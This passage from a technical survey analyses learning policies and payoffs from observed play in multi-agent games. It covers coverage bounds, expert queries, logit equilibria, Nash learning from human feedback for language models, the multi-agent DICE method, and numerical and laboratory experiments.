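where $|A|$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. To find $C$, take a player who best-responds to the copied opponent while that opponent plays as the expert did. The largest ratio between how often this player visits a state and how often the data do is one half of $C$, and the same ratio for the other player is the other half. $C$ is at least 2. With that value, four states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound requires about 900 million records for a 99% guarantee of a total gap below 1. The bound is surely far from tight, but it shows the cost of poor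 coverage, because ten times the $C$ requires a hundred times the records.

An earlier bound by Tang and colleagues divides by the frequency of the rarest state in the data, so it fails if the experts never visit one of the states. $C$ is infinite only if a best response to the copy visits a state missing from the data, as entering does in the entry game. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every algorithm that learns from fixed records, there is a game with infinite $C$ in which the gap doesn't shrink, even with unlimited records and known dynamics.

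The data must cover more than the states that a best response to the experts would reach. In the entry game, entering is a bad response to the expert player 1 but a good one to the copy. The later paper by Freihaut and colleagues therefore uses $C_{\max}$, which takes the worst case over all policies the copy might have. They prove that any method may need on the order of $C_{\max}/\alpha^2$ records for a gap of $\alpha$. Behavioural cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\alpha^2$, so no other method can improve on its dependence on $\alpha$.

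### Asking the experts

The learner can easily get the missing information if it can ask the experts what they would do in any state it chooses. In the entry game, it can enter on player 2's behalf and ask player 1's expert, who answers L.

The number of questions needed has fallen quickly. Freihaut and colleagues first gave two algorithms that need no coverage assumption. MAIL-BRO needs on the order of $1/\alpha^4$ questions and a subroutine that computes best responses, while MURMAIL avoids the subroutine but needs $1/\alpha^8$. Their later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, needs only $1/\alpha^2$, the best possible dependence on $\alpha$. Halving the gap multiplies the number of questions by 16 for MAIL-BRO, 256 for MURMAIL and 4 for MAIL-WARM. MAIL-WARM takes each state in turn and learns how one player can reach it while the other follows the expert policy. It then uses these routes to collect the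 experts' choices throughout the game.

Tang and colleagues had already proposed BLADES, an algorithm that queries experts, but it loops over every possible deviation. A player with two actions in each of 30 states has more than a billion deterministic deviations.

All of these guarantees assume that the answers come from an equilibrium policy. That is a strong assumption about human experts, who may never have faced the states in question.

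### Dominant strategies

Missing states do no harm if each expert's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others might do. Let $\epsilon$ be the copying error, defined as the sum of absolute differences between copied and expert action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit, for the player with the largest error. With $n$ players and payoffs between −1 and 1, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

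$$\text{Nash gap}\le\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The difficulty with the Nash gap is usually that the best deviation from the copied policies is unknown. Dominance settles this, because player $i$ can do no better than return to the expert policy $\pi_i^E$. Adding and subtracting the experts' value splits the gain into two parts:

$$V_i(\pi_i^E,\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)=\big[V_i(\pi_i^E,\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi^E)\big]+\big[V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\pi)\big]$$

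Each bracket is the difference in value between the experts' policies and policies that differ from them only through errors in copying. This difference depends on the errors in states the experts visit, which the data cover, and is at most $n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose the experts always defect and each copy cooperates 0.5% of the time, so that $\epsilon=0.01$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is 4, while the actual gap is 0.03 after scaling the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. Copying is much safer here than training on inferred payoffs, which could produce mutual cooperation from the same record of mutual defection. But few games have dominant strategies. In the entry game, staying out isn't dominant, because entering is better against a player 1 who chooses R.

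### Stable best responses

Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games in which best responses change only a little when the other players do. Suppose that whenever the others' policies differ from the experts' by at most $\epsilon$, every best response differs from the expert policy by at most $\delta(\epsilon)$, again averaged over the states the experts visit. The Nash gap is then at most

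$$\frac{2n\epsilon+\delta(\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Two policies can differ by at most 2, so the bound is useless when $\delta$ is 2. Bergerault and colleagues show that $\delta$ can jump to 2 for arbitrarily small errors, even in games where a perfect copy has a Nash gap of zero. In their example, discounting gives a state at the end of a long chain almost no weight in the average copying error, yet a mistake there changes a player's best response everywhere. They also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the game is known.

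The bound can also be uninformative when the learned policy is a perfect copy of the expert's. In matching pennies, every policy is a best response to an opponent who randomises equally. Always choosing heads is therefore a best response, and it differs from the expert policy by 1, so $\delta$ is at least 1 even for a perfect copy. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is then at least 100, although the actual gap is zero and no gap can exceed 20. The bound is this large because $\delta$ measures changes in policy, even when they don't affect the payoff.

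Entropy regularisation removes this problem by giving each player a single best response that changes gradually. Bergerault and colleagues suggest this link but don't derive a formula for $\delta$. For a one-round game with two players at temperature $\lambda$, the logit formula gives $\delta(\epsilon)=\epsilon/\lambda$, so a copying error of 0.01 at temperature 0.1 can shift the best response by at most 0.1. This result requires the experts to be at a logit equilibrium. The resulting bound applies to the regularised game, so bounding the Nash gap also requires adding the usual allowance for the entropy bonus.

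### Coverage from logit play

Logit players choose every action with positive probability, so with enough time their play reaches every state that a deviation could reach. In the entry game, a logit player 2 sometimes enters, and the record then contains choices of both L and R.

These events can be extremely rare. Zhang and colleagues show that in one round with payoffs between −1 and 1, no action's probability at temperature $\lambda$ falls below $e^{-2/\lambda}$ times its reference probability. With two actions and a uniform reference, this minimum is 0.068 at temperature 1 but only 0.00017 at temperature 0.25. In the entry game, entering lowers player 2's later payoffs by about 4.5 at $\gamma=0.9$, so at temperature 0.25 player 2 enters about once in 60 million games.

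Some states come up only after several unusual choices in a row, and the probabilities of those choices multiply. If each choice is worse than its alternative by 1, a player at temperature 0.25 makes one such choice in 56 opportunities, two in a row in about 3,100, and three in a row in about 170,000. Observing a state three such choices away 1,000 times therefore takes about 170 million games. The smallest action probability thus limits how well a log covers deviations, as well as how accurately an analyst can infer payoffs.

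A higher temperature makes these states more common, but it also moves the observed policies, and any perfect copy of them, further from a Nash equilibrium.

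## Language models trained on learned preference payoffs

Training a language model on human preferences can also mean solving a game with inferred payoffs. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the payoffs in a game between two policies competing to write the better answer. Developers then train the language model towards the equilibrium of that game.

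### From comparisons to a game

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually gives each answer $y$ a score $R(y)$. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{R(y')-R(y)})$. Scores put all answers in a single order, so they can't describe a population in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the score with a preference model that takes both answers as input. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the predicted chance that people prefer an answer drawn from policy $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. For a given prompt, the first player's payoff is

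$$J(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the second player's is $1-J$. The reference model $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically the language model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler terms penalise each player for departing from it, and $\lambda$ is again the temperature. Each prompt is a one-round game, so errors don't build up with the length of the game. If both players use the same policy, each wins half the comparisons, and the Nash gap without the penalty is at most one half.

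Recent versions keep the game but collect new comparisons during training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes online training in which the learner repeatedly draws answers from the current policy, gets a judgement of which is better, adds the result to the data and updates the policy.

The inferred payoffs can be quite inaccurate. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model and a Bradley–Terry model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. On reasoning questions, the preference model picked the better answer 94.8% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 87.8%. On difficult chat questions, both were right only about 65% of the time.

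### Why the game has one equilibrium

The uniqueness proof for two-player zero-sum games with entropy bonuses carries over to this game. The payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change either player's incentives. The reference model adds the same terms to the equations of any two equilibria, so these terms cancel when we subtract one equilibrium's equations from the other's. The game is symmetric, so both players use the same policy at the equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this policy is a logit equilibrium.

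The inferred game has one equilibrium at every positive temperature, even if the preference model is wrong, because one answer's win is the other's loss. This uniqueness was enough for safety when the payoffs came from an observed equilibrium, because training would return to that equilibrium. Comparisons between answers provide no such equilibrium, so the quality of the one policy that training should find depends on how accurate the payoffs are.

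### Three answers in a cycle

Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of people. One group prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. Across the whole population, each answer beats the next one in the cycle two-thirds of the time.

At the equilibrium without a penalty, all three answers must do equally well, so each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are equal here, so the policy gives each answer one-third of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score. But if the group that prefers A to B were slightly smaller, B would get the highest score, and a policy trained only to maximise the score would always answer B, which loses to A about two-thirds of the time.

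Munos and colleagues note that the equilibrium, by contrast, changes smoothly as the sizes of the groups change. This holds only while the learned preferences still form a cycle. Suppose the preference model is right about two pairs but underestimates how often people prefer C to A. The table shows the resulting policies with no penalty and with a penalty at temperature 0.1, using a reference model that gives each answer equally often.

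| Learned chance that C beats A | Policy without penalty (A, B, C) | Policy with penalty (A, B, C) | True win rate of a rival that always answers C: without penalty, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (correct) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 50%, 50% |
| 0.51 | 0.49, 0.03, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.23, 0.26 | 58%, 55% |
| 0.49 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.54, 0.22, 0.24 | 67%, 55% |

Without the penalty, a change of 0.02 in one learned preference makes the policy switch from mixing A and C to always answering A, and the game has infinitely many equilibria when that preference is exactly 0.50. With the penalty, the same change raises the probability of A by only 0.03.

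The uniform reference model happens to match the true equilibrium, which makes the penalty look less harmful than it is. If the reference model instead answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, then even with perfectly learned preferences the trained policy answers A 63% of the time, B 7% and C 30%. A rival that always answers C would beat it in 59% of comparisons. The Nash gap is still zero in the regularised game, because that rival would incur a large penalty for departing from the reference, but people comparing the answers would not apply that penalty.

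Training can sometimes find the equilibrium without a penalty. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an existing algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights update, converges to an equilibrium of the unpenalised game if that game has an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The cyclic game has such an equilibrium when the learned preference is 0.51 but not when it is 0.49. In either case the algorithm would be solving the inferred game, so faster convergence would not correct the wrong preference.

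### Preference errors and coverage

Ye and colleagues warn that a policy can do well under the learned preferences and badly under the true ones, because training pushes it towards answers whose payoffs the preference model overestimates. For a fixed set of comparisons, they use pessimism: they keep every preference model that fits the data reasonably well and choose the policy with the best worst case among them. With $n$ comparisons and probability at least $1-p$, its shortfall in the true regularised game is at most

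$$4\sqrt{\frac{2C\log(K/p)}{n}}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidate preference models, one of which must be correct. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares the candidates' errors when the equilibrium policy meets any rival with their errors on the data. With a million candidates and $C=10$, a 99% guarantee of a shortfall below 0.05 takes about 2.4 million comparisons.

For language models, $C$ is probably much larger. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier training run in which the trained model's answers were on average more than $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, times as likely under that model as under the original. They also measured an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 456 between two models of the Gemma family. This evidence is indirect, because $C$ measures errors in predicted preferences, and a preference model may generalise well to answers missing from the data. Computing $C$ itself requires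 knowing the equilibrium.

Alternatively, Ye and colleagues collect comparisons during training. One policy plays the equilibrium of the current inferred game, while a second searches for answers on which the candidate preference models disagree most. They prove that at least one of the resulting policies has a small shortfall, and use a validation set to choose among them. If ten rounds of training are enough, the theorem requires about 1.5 million comparisons per round for the same accuracy and confidence as above.

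Later proofs do not use pessimism. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtain the same $1/n$ rate as Zhang and colleagues, but from data that cover a single policy. This is consistent with the need to cover deviations, because the penalty keeps every possible equilibrium within a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$ of the reference model. That factor is about 22,000 at temperature $\lambda = 0.1$, and Wu and colleagues' bound on the total loss during online training includes it as a multiplier.

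Developers can also leave the language model as it is and solve a small game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws $N$ answers from the reference model, queries the preference model on the order of $N^2$ times, and computes an equilibrium over those answers. The bound on the resulting gap is proportional to the preference model's error times a coverage coefficient, so solving the game more accurately can't make up for errors in the preference model.

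### What the experiments measured

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model. If the preferences are known exactly and the policy has a separate probability for every answer, its divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\lambda^2(T+1))$. At temperature $\lambda = 0.1$, reaching a divergence of 0.01 takes up to 80,000 steps.

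"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tests a practical version of Nash-MD on text summarisation, comparing 14 models in pairs. The best Nash-MD model beat a model trained on Bradley–Terry scores in 59.8% of comparisons, and none of the other 13 models beat it. A model trained only to beat the reference did so 94.3% of the time but won 14.8% of comparisons with the score-trained model, as one would expect from training against a fixed opponent. These results rely on the judgement of another language model, PaLM 2 Large. Going unbeaten against 13 models is also weaker evidence than a small Nash gap, since nobody trained a new model specifically to defeat the winner.

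Ye and colleagues used a preference model based on LLaMA3-8B as a substitute for the true preferences, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. The online policy, trained with new comparisons, beat the best offline policy, trained on fixed data, 78% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge on a different set of prompts, the online policy's answers beat GPT-4's own in 17.7% of cases, compared with 9.4% for the offline policy. This fits the argument about coverage, but the online policy also had more labels.

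Ye and colleagues also varied the penalty for policies trained on fixed data. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the policies beat the original model in 88%, 80% and 71% of comparisons, and GPT-4 ranked the three in the same order. The results showed no sign that the weaker penalty had let training exploit errors in the preferences, but they tried no weight below 0.1.

Neither group of researchers asked people to judge the trained policies. Their experiments can show that one policy scores better than another under a learned judge, but not how often people would prefer it. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, that judge also generated the data.

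### Several agents with a shared task

The guarantee of a single equilibrium depends on the constant-sum payoffs, and it no longer holds when several language models work together. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which, for example, a coordinator sends a short instruction to three models that solve a problem separately. One agent may act as if the team will divide the work, while another acts as if it will debate and merge answers. The rewards are benchmark scores, such as 1 for a correct answer, so the difficulty is equilibrium selection, not errors in learned preferences.

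DICE adds an entropy bonus whose temperature can differ between agents and situations. Xie and colleagues state in a theorem that the equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a coupling constant $L_c$, which measures how strongly changes in the agents' policies reinforce one another. $L_c$ is zero in one-round zero-sum games and 0.5 in the matching game, where both players want exactly the same thing, so they are mistaken in describing $L_c=0$ as the fully cooperative case.

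They illustrate the theorem with two players who each get 1 for matching on L, 0.7 for matching on R and nothing for a mismatch. Here $L_c$ is 0.425, but the game has only one logit equilibrium at temperatures above about 0.26. Just above that threshold, each player chooses L 97% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.95. Making the equilibrium unique sacrifices little payoff in this game because L is both the more valuable convention and the better choice against a partner who acts at random. In the stag hunt, stag is the more valuable convention but hare is the better choice against a random partner, and entropy regularisation selects hare.

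Xie and colleagues prove that total regret, the payoff lost over training, stays bounded with the entropy bonus but can otherwise grow without limit when training keeps returning to a worse equilibrium. However, they measure regret against the better equilibrium when there is no bonus, and against the equilibrium the bonus selects when there is one. Two hunters who learn to hunt hare could therefore have bounded regret by the second measure while missing the higher payoff from hunting stag in every round.

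The theorem also fails as stated for games with many rounds if bonuses count towards later values, as they do in the paper's objective. Players can then gain by coordinating on larger bonuses, as in the earlier game without payoffs. Suppose that two players with two actions each stay at temperature 0.1 forever if their first actions match, and drop to 0.01 if they don't. DICE uses these two temperatures. At $\gamma=0.9$, matching is worth 0.56 in future bonuses, which produces three equilibria even though $L_c=0$. The paper's logit response formula avoids this counterexample by leaving out future bonuses, but it then no longer matches the objective.

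Xie and colleagues estimated $L_c$ directly only in a text version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where they froze two language models and trained a small added network to choose their actions. They report that the lowest temperature exceeded $L_c$ by 0.074, but the lowest temperature in their stated settings is 0.01, so the margin can't be larger than 0.01. Moderate regularisation gave the best score, with 18.7 at the default temperatures, compared with 14.3 without the bonus and 15.4 at temperatures four times as high, even though the reported margin was largest in the last case.

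The version of DICE that leaves the language models unchanged beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, according to the paper. Part of that gain comes from making eight attempts and selecting the best. With one attempt each, DICE averaged 79.8% and the same team with fixed settings averaged 78.5%.

In the cooking game Overcooked, DICE teams scored as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own, but so did teams that debated without an entropy bonus. When DICE failed on planning tasks with many constraints, the agents had usually settled on a consistent convention, but it produced sensible-looking plans that broke the task's hard constraints.

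## Numerical experiments in small games

Freihaut and Ramponi test their four-state counterexample numerically. In that game both players want to match, but payoffs fitted to one matching equilibrium can also turn mismatches into equilibria. They compute an equilibrium of the true game, choose payoffs that make it an equilibrium, and solve the inferred game. They then count the inferred game's equilibria that the true game lacks, pick an equilibrium at random, and measure its Nash gap in the true game. They repeat this 10,000 times.

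New equilibria appeared, but their average number and the average Nash gap are shown only as bars, on axes that end at 2. An average gap of 2 or less looks small, since a mismatch has a gap of 11 or 12 at $\gamma=0.9$. This is probably because the test solves only the first state, where a mismatch has a gap of 2 or 3 if later payoffs don't count.

### How the choice of payoffs affects the count

Freihaut and Ramponi say only that they use "any IRL algorithm" that makes the observed equilibrium feasible. The choice of algorithm matters because the mismatched equilibria depend on exact ties.

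Suppose the observed play is $(a_1,a_1)$, and an algorithm draws all eight payoffs in the first state independently from one continuous distribution. If it redraws whenever a draw is infeasible, ties have probability zero and no new pure equilibrium appears. If it moves each infeasible draw to the nearest feasible payoffs, each player has a tie with probability 1/2. At least one mismatched action pair is then an equilibrium with probability 7/16, and the average number of new pure equilibria is 0.5.

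| How the algorithm chooses payoffs | Draws with a new pure equilibrium | Average Nash gap, first state only | Average Nash gap, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard infeasible draws | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the nearest feasible payoffs | 44% | 0.57 | 2.6 |

The averages assume that training reaches one of the inferred game's pure equilibria at random. The average gap under the second rule grows to 23 at $\gamma=0.99$. This table leaves out equilibria in which the players randomise, and only those can cause harm under the first rule.

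Ties aren't needed if the observed players were playing the true game's randomised equilibrium. Reversing the sign of every payoff preserves that equilibrium, because both players remain indifferent, but it also makes both mismatches equilibria. The 10,000 runs therefore show that harmful payoffs can be drawn, but they don't measure how often a sensible algorithm would draw them.

### Observing logit play instead

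Freihaut and Ramponi repeat the test with observed logit play. They find no new pure equilibria, and the inferred payoffs correlate more strongly with the true ones, by both Pearson's coefficient and Spearman's rank coefficient.

New pure equilibria can appear under logit play, even in this game. When the first state is played alone at temperature 1.5, the only logit equilibrium has player 1 choosing $a_1$ 55% of the time and player 2 choosing it 45% of the time. The table shows how much better $a_1$ is than $a_2$ for each player.

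| Advantage of $a_1$ over $a_2$ | True payoffs | Other payoffs that fit the same play |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, against $a_1$ | 3 | −2 |
| Player 1, against $a_2$ | −2 | 2.17 |
| Player 2, against $a_1$ | 2 | −2.17 |
| Player 2, against $a_2$ | −3 | 2 |

Under the other payoffs both players want to mismatch, so $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(a_2,a_1)$ are new pure equilibria. Limiting the size of payoffs prevents this at low temperatures. When player 1 almost always chooses $a_1$, only an enormous payoff for player 2 against $a_2$ could offset a preference for the wrong response to $a_1$. With payoffs between −3 and 3, the logit equilibrium near $(a_1,a_1)$ rules out new pure equilibria up to a temperature of about 1.1.

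A count of pure equilibria also doesn't show which policies entropy-regularised training would produce. That training is meant to find logit equilibria of the inferred game, which can also be new and harmful, as the matching example with payoffs of −1 and +4 showed. The charts for logit observations include the count and the correlations but not the Nash gap.

Freihaut and Ramponi also recover payoffs by hand in the stag hunt from their earlier draft, whose hunters choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. If the analyst knows that both have the same payoff table and knows their temperatures (2 and 1), the two logit formulas are two equations in two unknowns. These are the advantage of stag with a stag-hunting partner, $x$, and the advantage of hare with a hare-hunting partner, $y$:

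$$0.89x-0.11y=2\log\frac{0.78}{0.22},\qquad 0.78x-0.22y=\log\frac{0.89}{0.11}$$

The solution is $x=2.97$ and $y=1.03$, close to the true values of 3 and 1. This rules out the misleading stag-hunt tables that a single Nash equilibrium allows. The result depends on the two hunters having different temperatures, because hunters with equal temperatures can settle on equal policies, which would make the two equations identical.

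The calculation is also sensitive to small errors in the observed frequencies. If the first hunter's observed frequency is 77% instead of 78%, the solution becomes $x=2.72$ and $y=0.00$, and hare loses the advantage that makes a joint hare hunt a strict equilibrium. A sampling error of one percentage point is typical after about 1,700 observed rounds. Both hunters mostly meet a partner who hunts stag, so their choices contain little information about the payoffs when the partner hunts hare.

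### Reusing payoffs after the environment changes

The stronger argument for inferring payoffs is that they still apply in a new environment, which Freihaut and Ramponi also test. They use a 3×3 grid adapted from Junling Hu and Michael Wellman, in which two agents walk to different goals. The observed agents learn a Nash equilibrium with Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning algorithm, on a grid where every move succeeds.

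Freihaut and Ramponi compare the Nash gaps of the inference method and behavioural cloning, which copies the observed actions, in three versions of the grid with up to about 8,000 samples. The inference method first estimates the feasible payoffs with a simulator. It then draws a random payoff function for each agent and looks for a nearby feasible one that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

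| Version of the grid | Result |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Copying has the smaller gap at first |
| Some upward moves succeed half the time | Copying still does reasonably well; inferred payoffs do better with enough samples |
| An obstacle blocks the way | The copied policy never gets agent 1 to its goal and has the largest possible gap; inferred payoffs do better |

Copying does better early on in the unchanged grid because it needs only the observed action in each state, while inferring payoffs also requires estimating the dynamics. Once the obstacle is in place, agent 1 keeps walking into it when following the copied policy. If the inferred payoffs favour the goal, training on them produces a new route.

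This result does not necessarily contradict the proofs that payoffs fitted to one equilibrium can be badly wrong at joint actions nobody has played, because those proofs allow more general payoffs than the method does. In the optimisation problem that Freihaut and Ramponi print, an agent's payoff depends only on the state, meaning where the agents stand, and not on which joint action they take there. This removes many of the free entries that caused the errors. The restriction happens to be correct in a grid with fixed goals, but it would exclude the true payoffs of the four-state game, whose first state pays different amounts for different joint actions.

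The wide margin also matters because it ensures that deviating from the observed play strictly lowers an agent's payoff, so the mismatched pure equilibria of the four-state game could not arise. The simulator supplies more information than a record of play would, because it covers states the agents never visit. The experiment is good evidence that inferred payoffs can transfer when their form is right, though it tests only one layout and two changes to it.

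### Wrong payoffs, right policies

In zero-sum games, logit play should be reproducible even from incorrect payoffs, provided the bonuses also sum to zero. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* reports simulations that support this. They all use a temperature of 2 and payoffs built from known features, with 100 repetitions of each setting.

The first simulation has a 4×6 payoff table and two unknown weights, which the observed play determines uniquely. As the sample size $N$ grows from a thousand rounds to a million, the errors in the estimated weights and payoff table shrink at close to the predicted rate of $1/\sqrt N$, as does the distance between the observed policies and those computed from the inferred payoffs.

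The second game has a 6×6 payoff table and six weights. Fewer than six of the ten equations for the weights are independent, so many sets of weights fit, and the method returns one of them. The error in the resulting payoffs does not shrink to zero with more data, but the policies computed from those payoffs still converge to the observed ones.

A Markov game with four states, five actions per player and six steps shows a milder version of the same pattern. The policy error in the table is the sum of the two players' total variation distances from the true equilibrium.

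| Sample size | Payoff error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, the policy error falls by a factor of 2.9, close to the $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ that theory predicts, but the payoff error falls by a factor of only 1.7. The four payoff errors fit a curve that levels off at about 1.25, so part of the error may remain no matter how much data the analyst collects. Each step has 100 payoffs, so a total error of 1.44 corresponds to an error of about 0.14 in a typical payoff, which is large because the paper's theory assumes payoffs between 0 and 1.

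The high temperature helps to explain the tiny policy errors. With payoffs in that range, no action in the last step can be more than $e^{1/2}\approx 1.65$ times as likely as another, so the players choose almost uniformly at random whatever the payoffs are. The high temperature also means that an accurate policy can still perform poorly. For example, a player at temperature 2 who chooses between actions worth 1 and 0 picks the worse one 38% of the time, and would gain 0.38 per round on average by always picking the better one. A policy that matches this player's exactly has the same Nash gap.

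### Estimating the temperature and the dynamics

These simulations assume that the analyst knows the temperature. Virk and colleagues estimate it together with the weights, after fixing the length of the weight vector at its true value of 1. Their main test uses random 10×10 zero-sum games with five features and a true temperature of 2. Averaged over 50 trials, the errors in the weights and the temperature shrink roughly as $N^{-0.49}$ and $N^{-0.48}$, respectively.

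They also compare their method with the standard one, which requires an assumed temperature. With 10,000 samples the errors are as follows.

| Temperature | Error in the weights | Error that the wrong scale alone would cause |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.12 | 0 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.14 | 0 |
| Assumed to be 4 | 1.04 | 1 |

The last column accounts for nearly all of the large errors, because assuming half or double the true temperature halves or doubles every weight. The relative weights and the Nash equilibria are the same in all four rows, and so are the predicted policies if the analyst computes them at the temperature used for the inference. Virk and colleagues nevertheless take the large errors as evidence that analysts need to estimate the temperature.

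Despite its name, the new method, Blind-IGT, needs the correct length of the weight vector, which the standard method doesn't. This may be why it does slightly better than the standard method does when given the correct temperature, although the difference is well within the variation between trials. When Virk and colleagues give Blind-IGT lengths from a tenth to ten times the true one, in 20×20 games with eight features, only the scale of the estimates suffers, as the theory predicts.

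The Markov games have eight states, five actions per player, a temperature of 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The largest payoff error shrinks at almost the same rate whether the analyst knows the dynamics ($N^{-0.50}$) or estimates them from the same data ($N^{-0.48}$). This is a fairly easy test of unknown dynamics, because the method fits $Q$ directly to the players' choices and uses the dynamics only at the end, to subtract the value of the next state. An analyst who trains policies for a changed environment relies on the dynamics far more.

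### Earlier experiments in larger games

Older work used larger games but had different aims. In *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018), Xingyu Wang and Diego Klabjan infer payoffs in zero-sum Markov games from players who are not at an equilibrium, whereas most of the later theory assumes that the observed play is optimal. They represent payoffs and policies with neural networks, and pit the observed players against equilibrium policies of the inferred game.

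Chun Kai Ling, Fei Fang and Zico Kolter published *What Game Are We Playing?* in the same year. They compute a logit equilibrium inside a neural network and adjust the payoffs until the equilibrium predicts the observed actions. Their examples are simplified poker and security games. The method succeeds if it predicts play well in games like those in the data.

Fu and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing how trained policies do in the true game. They estimated the Nash gap in Keep-Away and the trained bidder's earnings against new rivals in an auction. The auction is the more informative test, because a policy that copied the observed play well would also have passed the Keep-Away test.

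### What the measures can detect

The experiments differ most in what they measure.

| Experiment | Change after inference | Nash gap in the true game | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state game, Nash observations | None | Yes | New equilibria, correlation of payoffs |
| Four-state game, logit observations | None | Not shown | New pure equilibria, correlation of payoffs |
| 3×3 grid | Dynamics | Yes | None |
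| Zero-sum games, known temperature | None | No | Payoff error, policy error |
| Zero-sum games, estimated temperature | None | No | Error in weights, temperature and payoffs |
| Keep-Away | None | Yes, estimated | Comparison with demonstrators |
| Auction | Rivals | No | Bidder's average payoff |

Correlation with the true payoffs is a poor substitute for the Nash gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inferred payoffs that turned the game into a stag hunt have a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the true ones, but training on them can return mutual cooperation, which has a Nash gap of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. Copying payoffs, which give each player 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, have a correlation of only 0.45, but training on them returns mutual defection, which has a gap of zero. The stag-hunt payoffs are wrong at only one entry per player, but that entry determines whether cooperation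 is stable.

Payoff error has a similar weakness unless it is small at every joint action, in which case the $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ bound applies. An average over the whole table can hide one large error. It can also overstate the danger, as it did in the temperature experiment, where the errors of scale were harmless. Policy error is more useful when the opponent and dynamics stay the same, because policies close to the observed ones in every state have nearly the same Nash gap. If either changes, a policy can match the old one closely and still do badly, as the copied policy did in the blocked grid.

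Researchers could report the Nash gap in all of these simulations with little computation, because they chose the true game and know its payoffs and dynamics. Once the other player's trained policy is fixed, finding the best deviation is a single-player problem. In the six-step Markov game above, solving it means working backwards through 24 combinations of state and step for each player.

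## Evidence from human players and traffic

Entropy regularisation helps an analyst infer payoffs only if the observed players choose roughly as the logit formula predicts. For the analyst to reuse those payoffs elsewhere, the players' temperature must also stay the same across situations. Laboratory games can test both assumptions because the experimenter sets the payoffs. People in these games often favour better actions, as the formula predicts, but no single temperature describes them across games, or even within one game as they gain experience.

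### Temperatures fitted to laboratory games

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium, which generalises logit equilibrium, and fitted the logit version to several earlier experiments. They estimated the temperature by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

One of the experiments, by Jack Ochs, used a lopsided version of matching pennies. Player 1 earned about 1.11 cents if both players chose the first action and 0.28 if both chose the second. Player 2 earned 1.11 if their choices differed. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses each action half the time, because any other mix would lead player 2 to favour one action, and player 2 chooses the first action 20% of the time. A logit player 1 chooses the first action, which offers the larger prize, more than half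 the time.

Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated these fits. Economists usually report the inverse of the temperature, which the table converts.

| Rounds | First action, observed (players 1, 2) | First action, fitted (players 1, 2) | Temperature in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 53%, 37% | 62%, 38% | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 57%, 39% | 61%, 41% | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 61%, 30% | 61%, 30% | 0.30 |
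| 49–52 | 46%, 29% | 50%, 20% | Almost 0 |

The fit is excellent in rounds 33–48. In the last row, both players chose their more profitable action less than half the time, although the row looks like convergence to Nash equilibrium. A second method, which compares each player's choices with the payoffs they actually faced, gives an infinite temperature for the same rounds. Neither result describes the players well, though with only four rounds some of this could be chance.

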